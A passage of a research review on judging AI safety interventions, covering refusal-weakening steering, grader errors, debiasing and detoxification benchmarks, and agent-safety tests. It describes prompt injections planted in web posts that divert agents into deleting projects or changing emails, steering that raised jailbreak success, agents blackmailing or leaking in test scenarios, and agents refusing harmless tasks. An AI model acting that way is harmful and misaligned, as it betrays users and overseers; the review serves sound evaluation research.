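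Roll and colleagues compared lesions in attention layers, which pass information between words, with lesions in feed-forward layers, which process each word's activations separately. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They then used another language model to check the outputs for 21 symptoms adapted from aphasia tests, including repetition, invented words and unclear meaning.

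The researchers compared feed-forward and attention lesions only within the same model and layer and at the same severity. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions. The mix of symptoms also differed, with unclear meaning, for instance, more common after feed-forward lesions. The differences were small, usually one or two percentage points per symptom, but remained after the researchers matched the outputs for total number of symptoms.

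Lesions of equal severity can still do unequal damage, and Roll and colleagues note that they did not fully match theirs by functional impact. Lesions more than about 70% of the way through the models had almost no effect, so a sham lesion in a late layer would make nearly any early intervention look specific. Model size also mattered, and in a model with 7 billion parameters, destroying a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms.

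### A protocol for matched comparisons

Luo and colleagues combine several of these precautions in one evaluation protocol. They compare sparse interventions, which remove selected autoencoder features, with dense steering, which shifts all the activations along a single direction. Both interventions in their main test weakened refusal, so a larger effect meant more harmful answers. The same checks would apply to an intervention meant to strengthen it. The protocol has five requirements:

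- **Equal target effect.** The evaluator adjusts both interventions until they change the target behavior equally, then compares their side effects.
- **Equal size of change.** The evaluator adjusts both until they alter the activations equally, relative to the activations' original size, then compares the change in behavior.
- **Equal layers.** Both interventions act on the same layer, and ideally within the same set of directions.
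- **Coherence.** An answer counts as harmful only if it is also readable. An automatic check looks at length, variety of words, share of alphabetic characters and repeated phrases.
- **A second grader.** Llama Guard judges whether an answer is unsafe, and a separate classifier from HarmBench judges whether it actually carries out the request.

Luo and colleagues met the first requirement in Gemma-2-9B by matching the two methods on target effect, so both produced coherent harmful answers at nearly the same rate. At moderate strength, both preserved the model's ability about equally well. At the highest matched strength, the model scored 2.2 points lower on MMLU and 4.7 points lower on GSM8K with the sparse method than with dense steering.

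Matching by size of change gave a less stable result. The table shows the sparse method's effect on the percentage of coherent harmful answers minus the effect of dense steering, in percentage points.

| Relative size of change | Dense steering in all layers | Dense steering in the same layer | Same layer and same set of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15% | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 20% | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
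| About 30% | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

When Luo and colleagues confined dense steering to the one layer that the sparse method changes, dense steering had more effect for the same amount of change. The sparse method had seemed more effective when compared with dense steering in all layers, which spread its change thinly across the whole model. The second grader also favored dense steering in every same-layer comparison. Of the same-layer differences, only the −0.6 is too small to distinguish from zero.

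The sparse method's apparent advantage was even larger in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B. But Luo and colleagues ran the same-layer comparison only on Gemma-2-9B, so the advantage in the other two models may also come from applying the methods at different layers. They also tested interventions that strengthen refusal, which is closer to what a safety developer wants. In those tests, dense steering preserved ability better than the sparse method.

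Their random control again shows that the number of components removed is a misleading measure of an intervention's size. In Gemma-2-27B, removing 1,600 selected features changed the activations by 27.5%, while removing 1,600 random features changed them by 2.0%. The random removal had almost no effect on harmful answers, but its effect on the activations was also nearly fourteen times smaller. In Gemma-2-9B, the random removal hurt math far more than the targeted one did, which left the GSM8K score at 66%. Because a random control can be too weak to test one outcome and unexpectedly destructive on another, evaluators need to report how much it changes the activations as well as its effect on every test.

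### How graders label broken text

A grader can label incoherent text as harmful. When Luo and colleagues removed too many features from Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of its answers remained coherent, yet Llama Guard labeled many of the others unsafe. One person, who knew where the answers came from, read 30 of these and found that all were degenerate text. The same person read 30 answers that were both unsafe and coherent after a weaker intervention, and judged 25 of them meaningfully harmful.

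Requiring coherence did not solve the problem in Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model tested. After one sparse intervention, 47.7% of answers counted as both unsafe and coherent under Llama Guard, but only 0.8% did under the HarmBench classifier. Most of these answers apparently looked unsafe without fulfilling the request. The model also scored 44 to 50 points lower on GSM8K under the sparse interventions than under dense steering of equal size.

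The graders agreed much more closely on dense steering in the same small model (42.3% and 36.3%). They also agreed on sparse interventions in Llama-3.1-8B, which used prompts from the same source. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the sparse method's effect on the small model, not from the prompts.

Two graders can report similar totals but disagree about individual answers. For one intervention in Llama-3.1-8B, the graders' rates were 35.5% and 34.7%, but their Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was only 0.38. At those rates, this implies that they disagreed on about 28% of the answers. Evaluators should report agreement on individual answers along with each grader's total.

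Broken text can therefore make a safety intervention look worse than it is if the grader flags alarming words, or better than it is if the grader checks for usable instructions. As in refusal tests, a separate label for unusable answers removes both errors, as long as the grader can recognize them.

### How effects change with dose

Testing an intervention at several strengths can reveal damage that a test at one strength would miss. The table shows results for Gemma-2-27B under increasingly strong dense steering. The last column is the rate of coherent harmful answers divided by the rate of coherent answers.

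| Relative size of change | Coherent answers (%) | Coherent and harmful, of all answers (%) | Harmful, of coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.9 | 43.3 | 49 |
| 85% | 16.3 | 7.3 | 45 |
| 148% | 5.6 | 5.0 | 89 |

Between the first two strengths, the rate of harmful answers fell from 43% to 7% because the model had mostly stopped producing readable text. At both strengths, almost half of the coherent answers were harmful, so the drop does not show that stronger steering made the model safer. At the highest strength, so few answers were coherent that the 89% is a rough figure.

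For a safety intervention, the most useful plot shows the target behavior, the share of usable answers and performance on unrelated tasks at each intervention strength. If the target behavior falls while the other two hold steady over some range of strengths, the intervention is selective in that range. If all three fall together from the start, the evaluator has no reason to prefer targeted removal over general degradation as an explanation.

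Reducing the strength of steering doesn't necessarily make it more selective, and the choice of direction matters more. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, models small interventions with a linear approximation. Adding a direction d at strength α changes another feature by about α times the projection of d onto that feature's direction of sensitivity. Halving the strength would then halve both the intended effect and the side effect, leaving their ratio unchanged.

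Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured the stability and collateral spread of each feature's effects. Stability was how consistently a feature pushed the model's next-word scores in the same direction across contexts. Collateral spread was the number of other features that moved noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan then tried to predict both measures from properties of the feature known before steering, such as how close its direction is to those of other features.

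The predictions were somewhat useful for features that Duan had held out. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia-70M, only the difference in stability was reliable, and in Llama-3.1-8B, only the difference in collateral spread was. The best predictor varied between models. These statistics could help a developer choose which features to test, but they can't replace measuring the side effects.

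### Why beating a random control is not enough

If an intervention clearly outperforms many random ones of equal size, its effect depends on the chosen direction or weights and is more than generic damage. The intervention may still have changed other behavior. If a direction contributes to both harmful advice and frank medical advice, removing it will reduce harmful advice more than any random control does, but will also make the model less useful to patients. Random directions don't reveal this side effect, because removing them is unlikely to affect medical advice.

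Steering can weaken safety even when it targets something else. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models on traits such as self-awareness and power-seeking, then tested how often attacks got the models to give harmful answers. The attacks' average success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. An evaluator who checked only the intended trait and a general benchmark could have missed these increases.

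Li and Kasneci then searched for a part of each steering vector that reduced safety but contributed little to the intended effect. After they removed that part, the average attack success rates were 15.7%, 7.5% and 2.3%. The intended effects largely survived, and refusals of harmless requests changed little. So at least some side effects can be separated from the intended effect. But the search required a measure of each behavior to preserve, and behavior that wasn't measured may still have changed.

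Ke and colleagues instead limit when the intervention acts. They studied models that call external tools when they shouldn't, or fail to call them when they should. They use a detector to estimate the risk of a mistake from a few of the model's neurons, and steer only if that risk is high enough. Across six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while accuracy on tasks that required a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering on every prompt had also reduced unnecessary calls, but it reduced legitimate ones too.

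In their controls, random sets of neurons detected mistakes almost as well as the selected neurons did, but steering along random directions was much worse at correcting them. Good detection is therefore not evidence that steering along the same neurons will be selective.

The detector makes side effects easier to limit and measure. When it doesn't fire, the model's computation is unchanged, so the intervention can't have side effects on that prompt. An evaluator of a safety intervention built this way would still need to measure how often the detector fires on harmless requests and how the answers change when it does.

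## Cases in which a safety score improved as ability fell

Many published safety results lack a sham edit of equal size, so readers have to judge an intervention from scores before and after it. Research on social bias suits this kind of comparison because one of its standard tests measures bias and ability on the same material. Several debiasing methods improved the bias score while ability fell, much as SSD lowered hazardous-biology scores along with general knowledge. The loss of ability may have caused the better bias score or only accompanied it.

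### A test on which guessing earns a perfect score

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had crowdworkers write contexts with three possible completions each, and kept 16,995 of them. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (unrelated). The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each completion and derives two scores:

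- The **stereotype score** is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the stereotype above its opposite. The ideal is 50.
- The **language-modeling score** is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful completion above the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.

A model that chose at random would prefer the stereotype half the time, which is a perfect stereotype score. Only its language-modeling score, also 50, would reveal the problem. More generally, if damage makes a model guess on a share f of the comparisons, each score becomes

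50 + (1 − f)·(original score − 50).

A model can also move closer to the ideal stereotype score of 50 by losing some ordinary knowledge. In "The chef made ___ food", the stereotype is "delicious" and its opposite is "disgusting". Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that preferring the stereotype is probably useful there.

CrowS-Pairs, another common test, has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" in place of "trailers". A model that guesses scores 50% here too, and the test has no unrelated option that would show it was guessing.

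### GPT-2 after five debiasing methods

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, applied five methods to the smallest GPT-2 model. Two of them, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and Dropout, train the model further on Wikipedia. CDA swaps gendered words in the text, and Dropout randomly disables more of the network during training. INLP, the removal method from the probing experiments, deletes directions that predict gender. SentenceDebias deletes the main directions in which activations differ between sentences that are identical except for words such as "he" and "she". Self-Debias prompts the model for discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt made more likely, without changing the model's weights or activations.

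The table shows results for gender. The ICAT column combines the two StereoSet scores.

| Version | Stereotype score | Perplexity | Language-modeling score | Approximate ICAT | GLUE average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.65 | 30.2 | 91.0 | 68 | 73.0 |
| CDA | 64.02 | 35.3 | 90.4 | 65 | 74.2 |
| Dropout | 63.35 | 37.4 | 90.4 | 66 | 73.2 |
| INLP | 60.17 | 42.5 | 91.6 | 73 | 73.1 |
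| Self-Debias | 60.84 | 31.9 | 89.1 | 70 | not applicable |
| SentenceDebias | 56.05 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 77 | 72.6 |

SentenceDebias had the best stereotype score but harmed language modeling the most, more than doubling perplexity on Wikipedia text. Self-Debias barely changed perplexity but improved the stereotype score by only 1.8 points, a net change of about 14 of the roughly 770 examples in the gender part of the test.

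Guessing alone doesn't explain the SentenceDebias result. To lower the stereotype score from 62.65 to 56.05, the model would have had to guess on 52% of the comparisons, and its language-modeling score would have dropped to about 70 instead of 87.4. But the model's preference between "soft" and "determined" is weaker than its preference between "soft" and "fish", so moderate damage could disrupt the stereotype comparisons first. An evaluator could test this by removing random directions until perplexity reached 65.5. If the stereotype score stayed near 62, the choice of directions must have mattered.

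The other rows show that lost fluency doesn't always lower the stereotype score. CDA and Dropout raised both perplexity and the stereotype score. INLP and Self-Debias are nearly a matched comparison because their stereotype scores differ by less than a point. INLP's perplexity was over ten points higher, which suggests that much of its fluency loss was probably unnecessary for a score of about 60. The ranking is reversed on the language-modeling score, which rose slightly for INLP and fell for Self-Debias.

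Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and found performance mostly unaffected. They suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what debiasing removed. A steady GLUE average therefore shows that the damage was repairable, not that there was none. Fine-tuning might also restore the bias, which could be checked by measuring the stereotype score again afterwards.

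### Why multiplying the two scores is not enough

To discourage improvements of this kind, Nadeem and colleagues combined the scores into the idealized context association test (ICAT) score:

ICAT = L × min(S, 100 − S)/50,

where L is the language-modeling score and S the stereotype score. An ideal model gets 100, a model that always prefers the stereotype gets 0, and a random one gets 50.

The combined score is about 68 for the original GPT-2 (91.01 × 37.35/50) and about 77 for the SentenceDebias version (87.43 × 43.95/50). These figures are approximate because Meade and colleagues computed the language-modeling score on the whole StereoSet test set but the stereotype score only on the gender part. Even so, the SentenceDebias version has the highest combined score despite having the worst perplexity.

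ICAT can rise even when a model loses much of its language-modeling ability. If a method brought GPT-2's stereotype score to exactly 50, the language-modeling score could fall from 91 to 68 before ICAT dropped below its original value. At 68, the model would prefer nonsense in 32% of comparisons instead of 9%.

Guessing can even raise ICAT when the model is more biased. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gender stereotype score of 72.25 and a language-modeling score of 95.81 for Llama-3-8B, which gives an ICAT of 53. Replacing half of the model's choices with coin flips would change the two scores to about 61 and 73 and raise ICAT to 57. Evaluators should therefore report both scores separately, along with a fluency measure from outside the bias test.

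### Near-ideal scores from models that lost their language ability

BiasEdit trains small networks to calculate changes to a few of a model's weights. Its debiasing loss measures how differently the model treats a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. A model that treated all sentences alike would have a debiasing loss of zero, even if it were useless. The method therefore adds a retention term, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions for an unrelated completion.

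Xu and colleagues tested the method with and without this term. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of their method, BiasUnlearn, in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. BiasUnlearn uses NPO to suppress stereotyped sentences, and its retention term trains the model on their opposites. The BiasEdit rows cover gender bias, and the BiasUnlearn rows cover all types of bias in StereoSet.

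| Model and version | Stereotype score | Language-modeling score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, original | 65.58 | 93.39 | 64 |
| BiasEdit without retention | 52.55 | 41.03 | 39 |
| Complete BiasEdit | 49.42 | 84.57 | 84 |
| GPT-2 large, original | 64.26 | 92.49 | 66 |
| BiasUnlearn without retention | 47.56 | 57.72 | 55 |
| Complete BiasUnlearn | 53.73 | 92.95 | 86 |

Without retention, BiasEdit brought the stereotype score within three points of the ideal of 50, but the language-modeling score fell by 52 points to 41. That is below chance, so the model preferred meaningless completions like "fish" more than half the time. The complete method came even closer to 50 and lost only 8.8 points of language-modeling score, so most of the loss in ability was not needed to improve the stereotype score. ICAT detects the damage in both cases because it was so severe.

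The language-modeling score is a weaker check on the complete BiasEdit method, because the method's retention term trains on the same kind of unrelated completion that the score uses. After debiasing, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell on two other benchmarks, from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 80.8% to 78.9% on OpenBookQA, a science test.

### Later debiasing results

In the BiasUnlearn experiments, Llama-3-8B's overall stereotype score fell from 67.7 to 51.7, while its language-modeling score fell by only 0.4 points. The instruction-tuned version's conversation rating on MT-Bench fell only slightly, from 7.83 to 7.68. These results are good evidence that a model can reach a near-ideal stereotype score without a large loss of ability.

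Self-Debias did little damage to GPT-2 but far more to newer models. In the BiasEdit tests, it cut Llama-3-8B's language-modeling score from 95.8 to 55.8, leaving the model barely able to tell sense from nonsense. The gender stereotype score fell only from 72.3 to 65.5, while guessing would have produced about 53, so the model kept much of its preference for stereotypes. Liu and colleagues measured a similar loss, but both groups used code from Meade and colleagues, so a shared fault in the implementation is possible.

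Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, argue that changing only the embeddings of occupation words (the numbers that represent them at the model's input) can avoid the trade-off. In GPT-2 small, the stereotype score fell from 55.77 to 49.02 with no change in the language-modeling score. But nearly all the reported language-modeling scores are whole multiples of 1/57, which suggests that the test had only 57 examples and that about four of them account for the improvement. In GPT-2 medium, perplexity doubled from 18.5 to 36.9 while the language-modeling score again stayed the same, so a small test made of easy comparisons can miss a substantial loss of fluency.

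*DebiasRAG* (2026) reports improvements in both stereotyping and language modeling. The method adds retrieved text to the prompt instead of retraining the model. The stereotype score went from 57.6 to 49.72, the language-modeling score rose by about 9%, and ICAT rose from 70.0 to 90.53. Lost ability is unlikely to explain this result, although the added text may itself make sensible completions more probable.

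Lan, Wang and colleagues reduced Llama 2's gender stereotype score from 70.60 to 55.45 in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026). They trained the model to make the same predictions for prompts that differ only in a demographic word. A model that ignored its prompts would also meet this objective, so ability checks are needed to detect that. Their main check was GLUE, and they fine-tuned every model on it except Llama 2, whose average fell from 52.31 to 52.00. Testing without fine-tuning is better, but Llama 2 began at only 59% on two of the two-choice tasks, where guessing scores about 50%, so it had little ability to lose on them.

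*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) also reports steady GLUE results. DistilBERT, a small language model, averaged 0.79 before debiasing and 0.79 or 0.80 afterwards, depending on the target distribution. The study averaged its results over five debiased copies, so they are less likely to reflect a lucky training run. However, a steady GLUE average still can't rule out damage that fine-tuning repairs.

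It is better to measure both safety and ability scores throughout training, as *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) does after every pass through the data. Evaluators can then compare two methods when their stereotype scores are equal. For SentenceDebias, they could subtract only as much of the bias directions as needed to match Self-Debias's stereotype score of 60.84, then compare the two methods' perplexities.

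### Untargeted damage can make bias look worse

Compression is another control because developers use it to save memory and computation, not to change a model's social biases. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits. If damage always made a model look fairer, heavier quantization should improve its bias scores.

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), by contrast, found that bias worsened as precision fell. More questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer began to do so, and models chose "unknown" less often. The test's format probably explains part of this. On a question with three options, one of them "unknown", a careful model might almost never choose the stereotype, while a model that guesses would choose it a third of the time. Guessing moves a score toward chance level, so it makes a model look better or worse depending on where its score started.

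Results also vary with the behavior and the type of compression. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), quantization increased stereotyping but reduced toxicity. The paper also describes earlier work by Gonçalves and Strubell in which distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, reduced social bias but also made models less effective. *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness* (2022) found less gender bias in smaller models but no obvious effect of distillation on StereoSet. It notes that its experiment may be too weak to be convincing.

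The useful control for a debiasing method is a copy of the same model, compressed until it loses the same amount of fluency. If compressing GPT-2 to a perplexity of 65.5 also brought its stereotype score to about 56, general damage would be enough to explain the SentenceDebias result.

### Less toxic text, at a cost to some groups

An intervention can do most of its damage to particular groups of people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, on equivalent tweets in African-American English, and on tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

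PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's activations, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the identity tweets. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and another method, GeDi, raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting. Crowdworkers judged all four methods' continuations less toxic than the original model's, but of lower quality when the prompt was in African-American English.

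In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar loss of ability in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed documents with high toxicity scores from its training data and also filtered its outputs. When they sampled 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, the chance that an automatic classifier rated at least one as toxic fell from 44% to 17% with the strictest data filter, and to 1% when they also filtered outputs. Human raters also found less toxicity. But the model became worse at predicting text, especially text about or by marginalized groups.

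The strictest data filter left only 22% of the documents, so some of the loss of ability may come from less varied training data. Training another model on a random 22% of the documents would measure how much. It would also show whether training on fewer documents is enough to lower toxicity.

Xu and colleagues trace the uneven damage to the toxicity labels. Annotators often mistake African-American English for toxic language, and many toxic comments target minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and words for minority groups with toxicity. Methods that rely on such a classifier also steer the model away from harmless text.

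If the evaluator's classifier wrongly flags African-American English or mentions of gay people as toxic, a model can score better by losing the ability to produce them. It will trigger fewer false alarms, even if it produces just as much real abuse. To measure how much of an improvement comes from this, evaluators can compare the original and detoxified models on continuations with the same mix of dialects and topics, and have people who know the dialects judge them.

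## Comparisons across many models and the role of ability

Many safety claims are based on comparing different models instead of one model before and after a change. The models usually differ in general ability too, which can raise or lower a safety score by itself. To check for this, researchers rank many models on both ability and safety and measure how closely the rankings agree.

### An ability score from ordinary benchmarks

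Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, in a table with one row per model.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the weights w, with squares that add to one, for which the weighted sum of the columns varies most between models. This is the first principal component.
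4. Use the sum aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ as the ability score of model i, where zᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark j.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the ability scores and each set of safety scores, after reversing any safety score for which lower means safer.

The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results, so this single number summarizes them fairly well.

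| Safety benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs (avoiding stereotypes) | 0.29 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreak prompts | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking hazardous knowledge of biology) | −0.88 |

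Ordinary ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test does. Ren and colleagues found a close correlation with ability in around half of the safety benchmarks. They call presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety "safetywashing". A developer could do this with these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

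The negative correlations indicate the opposite problem, that a model can get a better safety score by losing ability. Weak models get the best safety scores on WMDP because they know little about any subject, so damaging a model can improve its score, as happened with the unlearning method SSD. Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, since greater ability makes the score worse. But that same relationship is a problem when evaluating unlearning methods, because they can reduce a model's general ability.

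A negative correlation doesn't prove that inability explains the safer scores. More able models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer the user preferred, though a weak model could presumably do that too.

### Agents that fail at harmful tasks

Inability can be especially misleading in tests of agents, because an agent may need to complete many steps correctly to cause harm. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They planted the instructions in posts and comments on copies of two websites. A user might ask the agent to add a thumbs-up to a post, while the hidden instructions were to delete a project or change the account's email address. An AI judge decided whether the attack had diverted the agent, and a program checked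 whether the agent had finished the attacker's task.

The attacks diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The table shows three of the agents, each tested on 84 cases.

| Agent | Diverted (%) | Finished the attacker's task (%) | Finished the user's task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
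| o1, with training to rank instructions by source | 86 | 17 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with the same kind of training | 54 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its instructions | 17 | 0 | 87 |

GPT-4o-mini finished less than a third of its users' simple tasks. The attacks diverted it more than half the time, but it looks as secure as GPT-4o if only finished attacks count.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) shows how greater ability can make an agent more harmful even when its refusals don't change. It tested coding agents that act in the physical world, and none of them refused a task or asked for confirmation. GPT-6-Astra reached an unsafe state in 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. Since it never refused, the lower rate at low effort isn't evidence of restraint. The percentages are consistent with only about 35 episodes per setting, so the size of the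 increase is uncertain.

An agent's failure at a task can also look like refusal. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, found that some agents refused more harmful tasks when the tasks required longer sequences of tools. They call this the "Complexity Paradox" and attribute it to agents failing at planning. But when they told the agents which tool to use at each step, refusals rose in all eight models, from 27% to 70% in one case. This doesn't fit their explanation well, because the help should have reduced apparent refusals if failed planning were the main source of them.

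Their harmless control tasks are more informative. When Qwen3-32B had to choose its own tools, it refused 16% of the harmful tasks and 19% of the harmless ones. Its refusals therefore had little to do with harm, which the harmful tasks alone would not have shown.

### A benchmark that rewards one answer to everything

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection. *AgentHarm* (2024) tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

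R-Judge's main score is F1, which also gave credit for refusing everything in the refusal tests. Here, in 2T/(2T + F + M), T stands for the unsafe records flagged, F for the safe records flagged and M for the unsafe records missed, each as a share of all records. Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" has T = π, F = 1 − π and M = 0. Therefore

F1 = 2π/(2π + 1 − π) = 2π/(1 + π).

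In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If an intervention destroyed this ability in one of the five and left it answering "unsafe" every time, its F1 would rise by at least 0.12.

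Balanced accuracy gives no such reward. It averages the share of unsafe records that a model flags and the share of safe records that it clears. A model that flags a share u of all records regardless of their content has a balanced accuracy of (u + (1 − u))/2 = 0.5 for any u. Similarly, r + a − 100 was zero for any model that ignored the request's content.

Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of the safe records and o3-mini cleared 97%, yet their F1 scores were almost the same. The F1 of o3-mini was 0.702, and Llama's published results imply about 0.70. Their balanced accuracies differed much more, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, so Llama did hardly better than a model that ignores the records.

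### Failed attempts and unusable output

Wang and colleagues calculate safety on AgentHarm as one minus the average share of a harmful task's grading criteria that the agent meets. An agent that tries to commit fraud but calls the wrong tool can therefore get the same score as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score, 0.89, of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. The more capable Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.39.

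Inability probably explains part of Llama-3.1-8B's lead, since it also struggled to produce usable output on InjecAgent. But the AgentHarm ranking doesn't reflect only inability. AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.69 with refusal rates that another AI judge measured in the same runs. It also correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreak prompts in a separate test, after adjustment for performance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this correlation is some evidence that AgentHarm measures what it is meant to. However, two models had no AgentHarm result, and with some assumed scores for them, the uncertainty range for this correlation includes zero.

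InjecAgent's results depend on how the evaluator counts invalid answers. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 answers were valid, compared with 297 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted under three ways of counting the invalid answers.

| Treatment of invalid answers | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemini-2.5-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 31.9 | 71.0 |
| Count them as successful attacks | 12.3 | 70.3 |
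| Count them as safe | 73.7 | 71.3 |

If invalid output counts as safe, Llama-3.1-8B ranks above a model that resisted more than twice as large a share of attacks among its valid answers. Excluding invalid output doesn't make the comparison fair either, because less able models tended to produce more of it, so each model is scored on a different set of test cases. Reporting the share of valid answers along with the highest and lowest possible scores at least shows how much the results depend on how invalid output is counted.

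### How many models a correlation needs

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between the share of safe records that a model cleared on R-Judge and its safety on AgentHarm. Their initial comparison of seven models had shown a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64, which could suggest that models avoid harmful tasks by being suspicious of everything. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

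Eighteen models is still a small sample. Leaving out a single developer's models changed the +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which developer was left out. AgentDojo had results for only five models, too few to draw any conclusion about its agreement with the others.

The relationship between ability and safety was also uncertain in fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, the correlation between ability and avoiding these actions was −0.44, so the more able models tended to behave worse. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 40 models, and the uncertainty ranges of both estimates include zero. Wang and colleagues left MiniMax-M3 out of the larger comparison because its answers were often cut off, which would have made it look safe whether or not it was.

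The average also hides large differences between developers. More able models tended to be safer in these scenarios among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59), but less safe among Qwen's and Mistral's (−0.90 and −1.00). Each correlation comes from only four to eight models, but together they are a good reason not to apply the overall trend to any one developer's next model.

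*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared model rankings from AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a test of whether agents break rules to meet targets. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.25 that unrelated rankings would average. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, but every prompt injection in AgentDojo succeeded against it. Ten of the 11 models with complete results tied at zero successful attacks on InjecAgent, so that benchmark provided almost no ranking to compare. Even so, the results don't support using any one of these scores as a general measure of an agent's safety.

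### Scoring attempts, progress and completion separately

Evaluators can tell whether an agent is unwilling or unable to do a harmful task by recording whether it tried, how far it got and whether it finished. They also need harmless tasks of equal difficulty, with similar tools and numbers of steps. The invented results below are for one agent before an intervention and for two possible outcomes afterward.

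| Version of the agent | Attempted harmful tasks (%) | Completed at least half the steps (%) | Finished harmful tasks (%) | Finished harmless tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| More restrained | 10 | 8 | 7 | 70 |
| Less able | 90 | 35 | 7 | 8 |

Both modified agents finish 7% of the harmful tasks. The less able one attempts as many harmful tasks as before, but also fails at harmless ones. Dividing the completion rate on harmful tasks by the rate on harmless tasks gives 0.86 for the original agent, 0.10 for the restrained agent and 0.88 for the less able one. A large drop in this ratio is evidence of a change specific to harmful tasks, if the two sets of tasks are equally difficult. The ratio becomes unreliable when an agent finishes very few harmless tasks.

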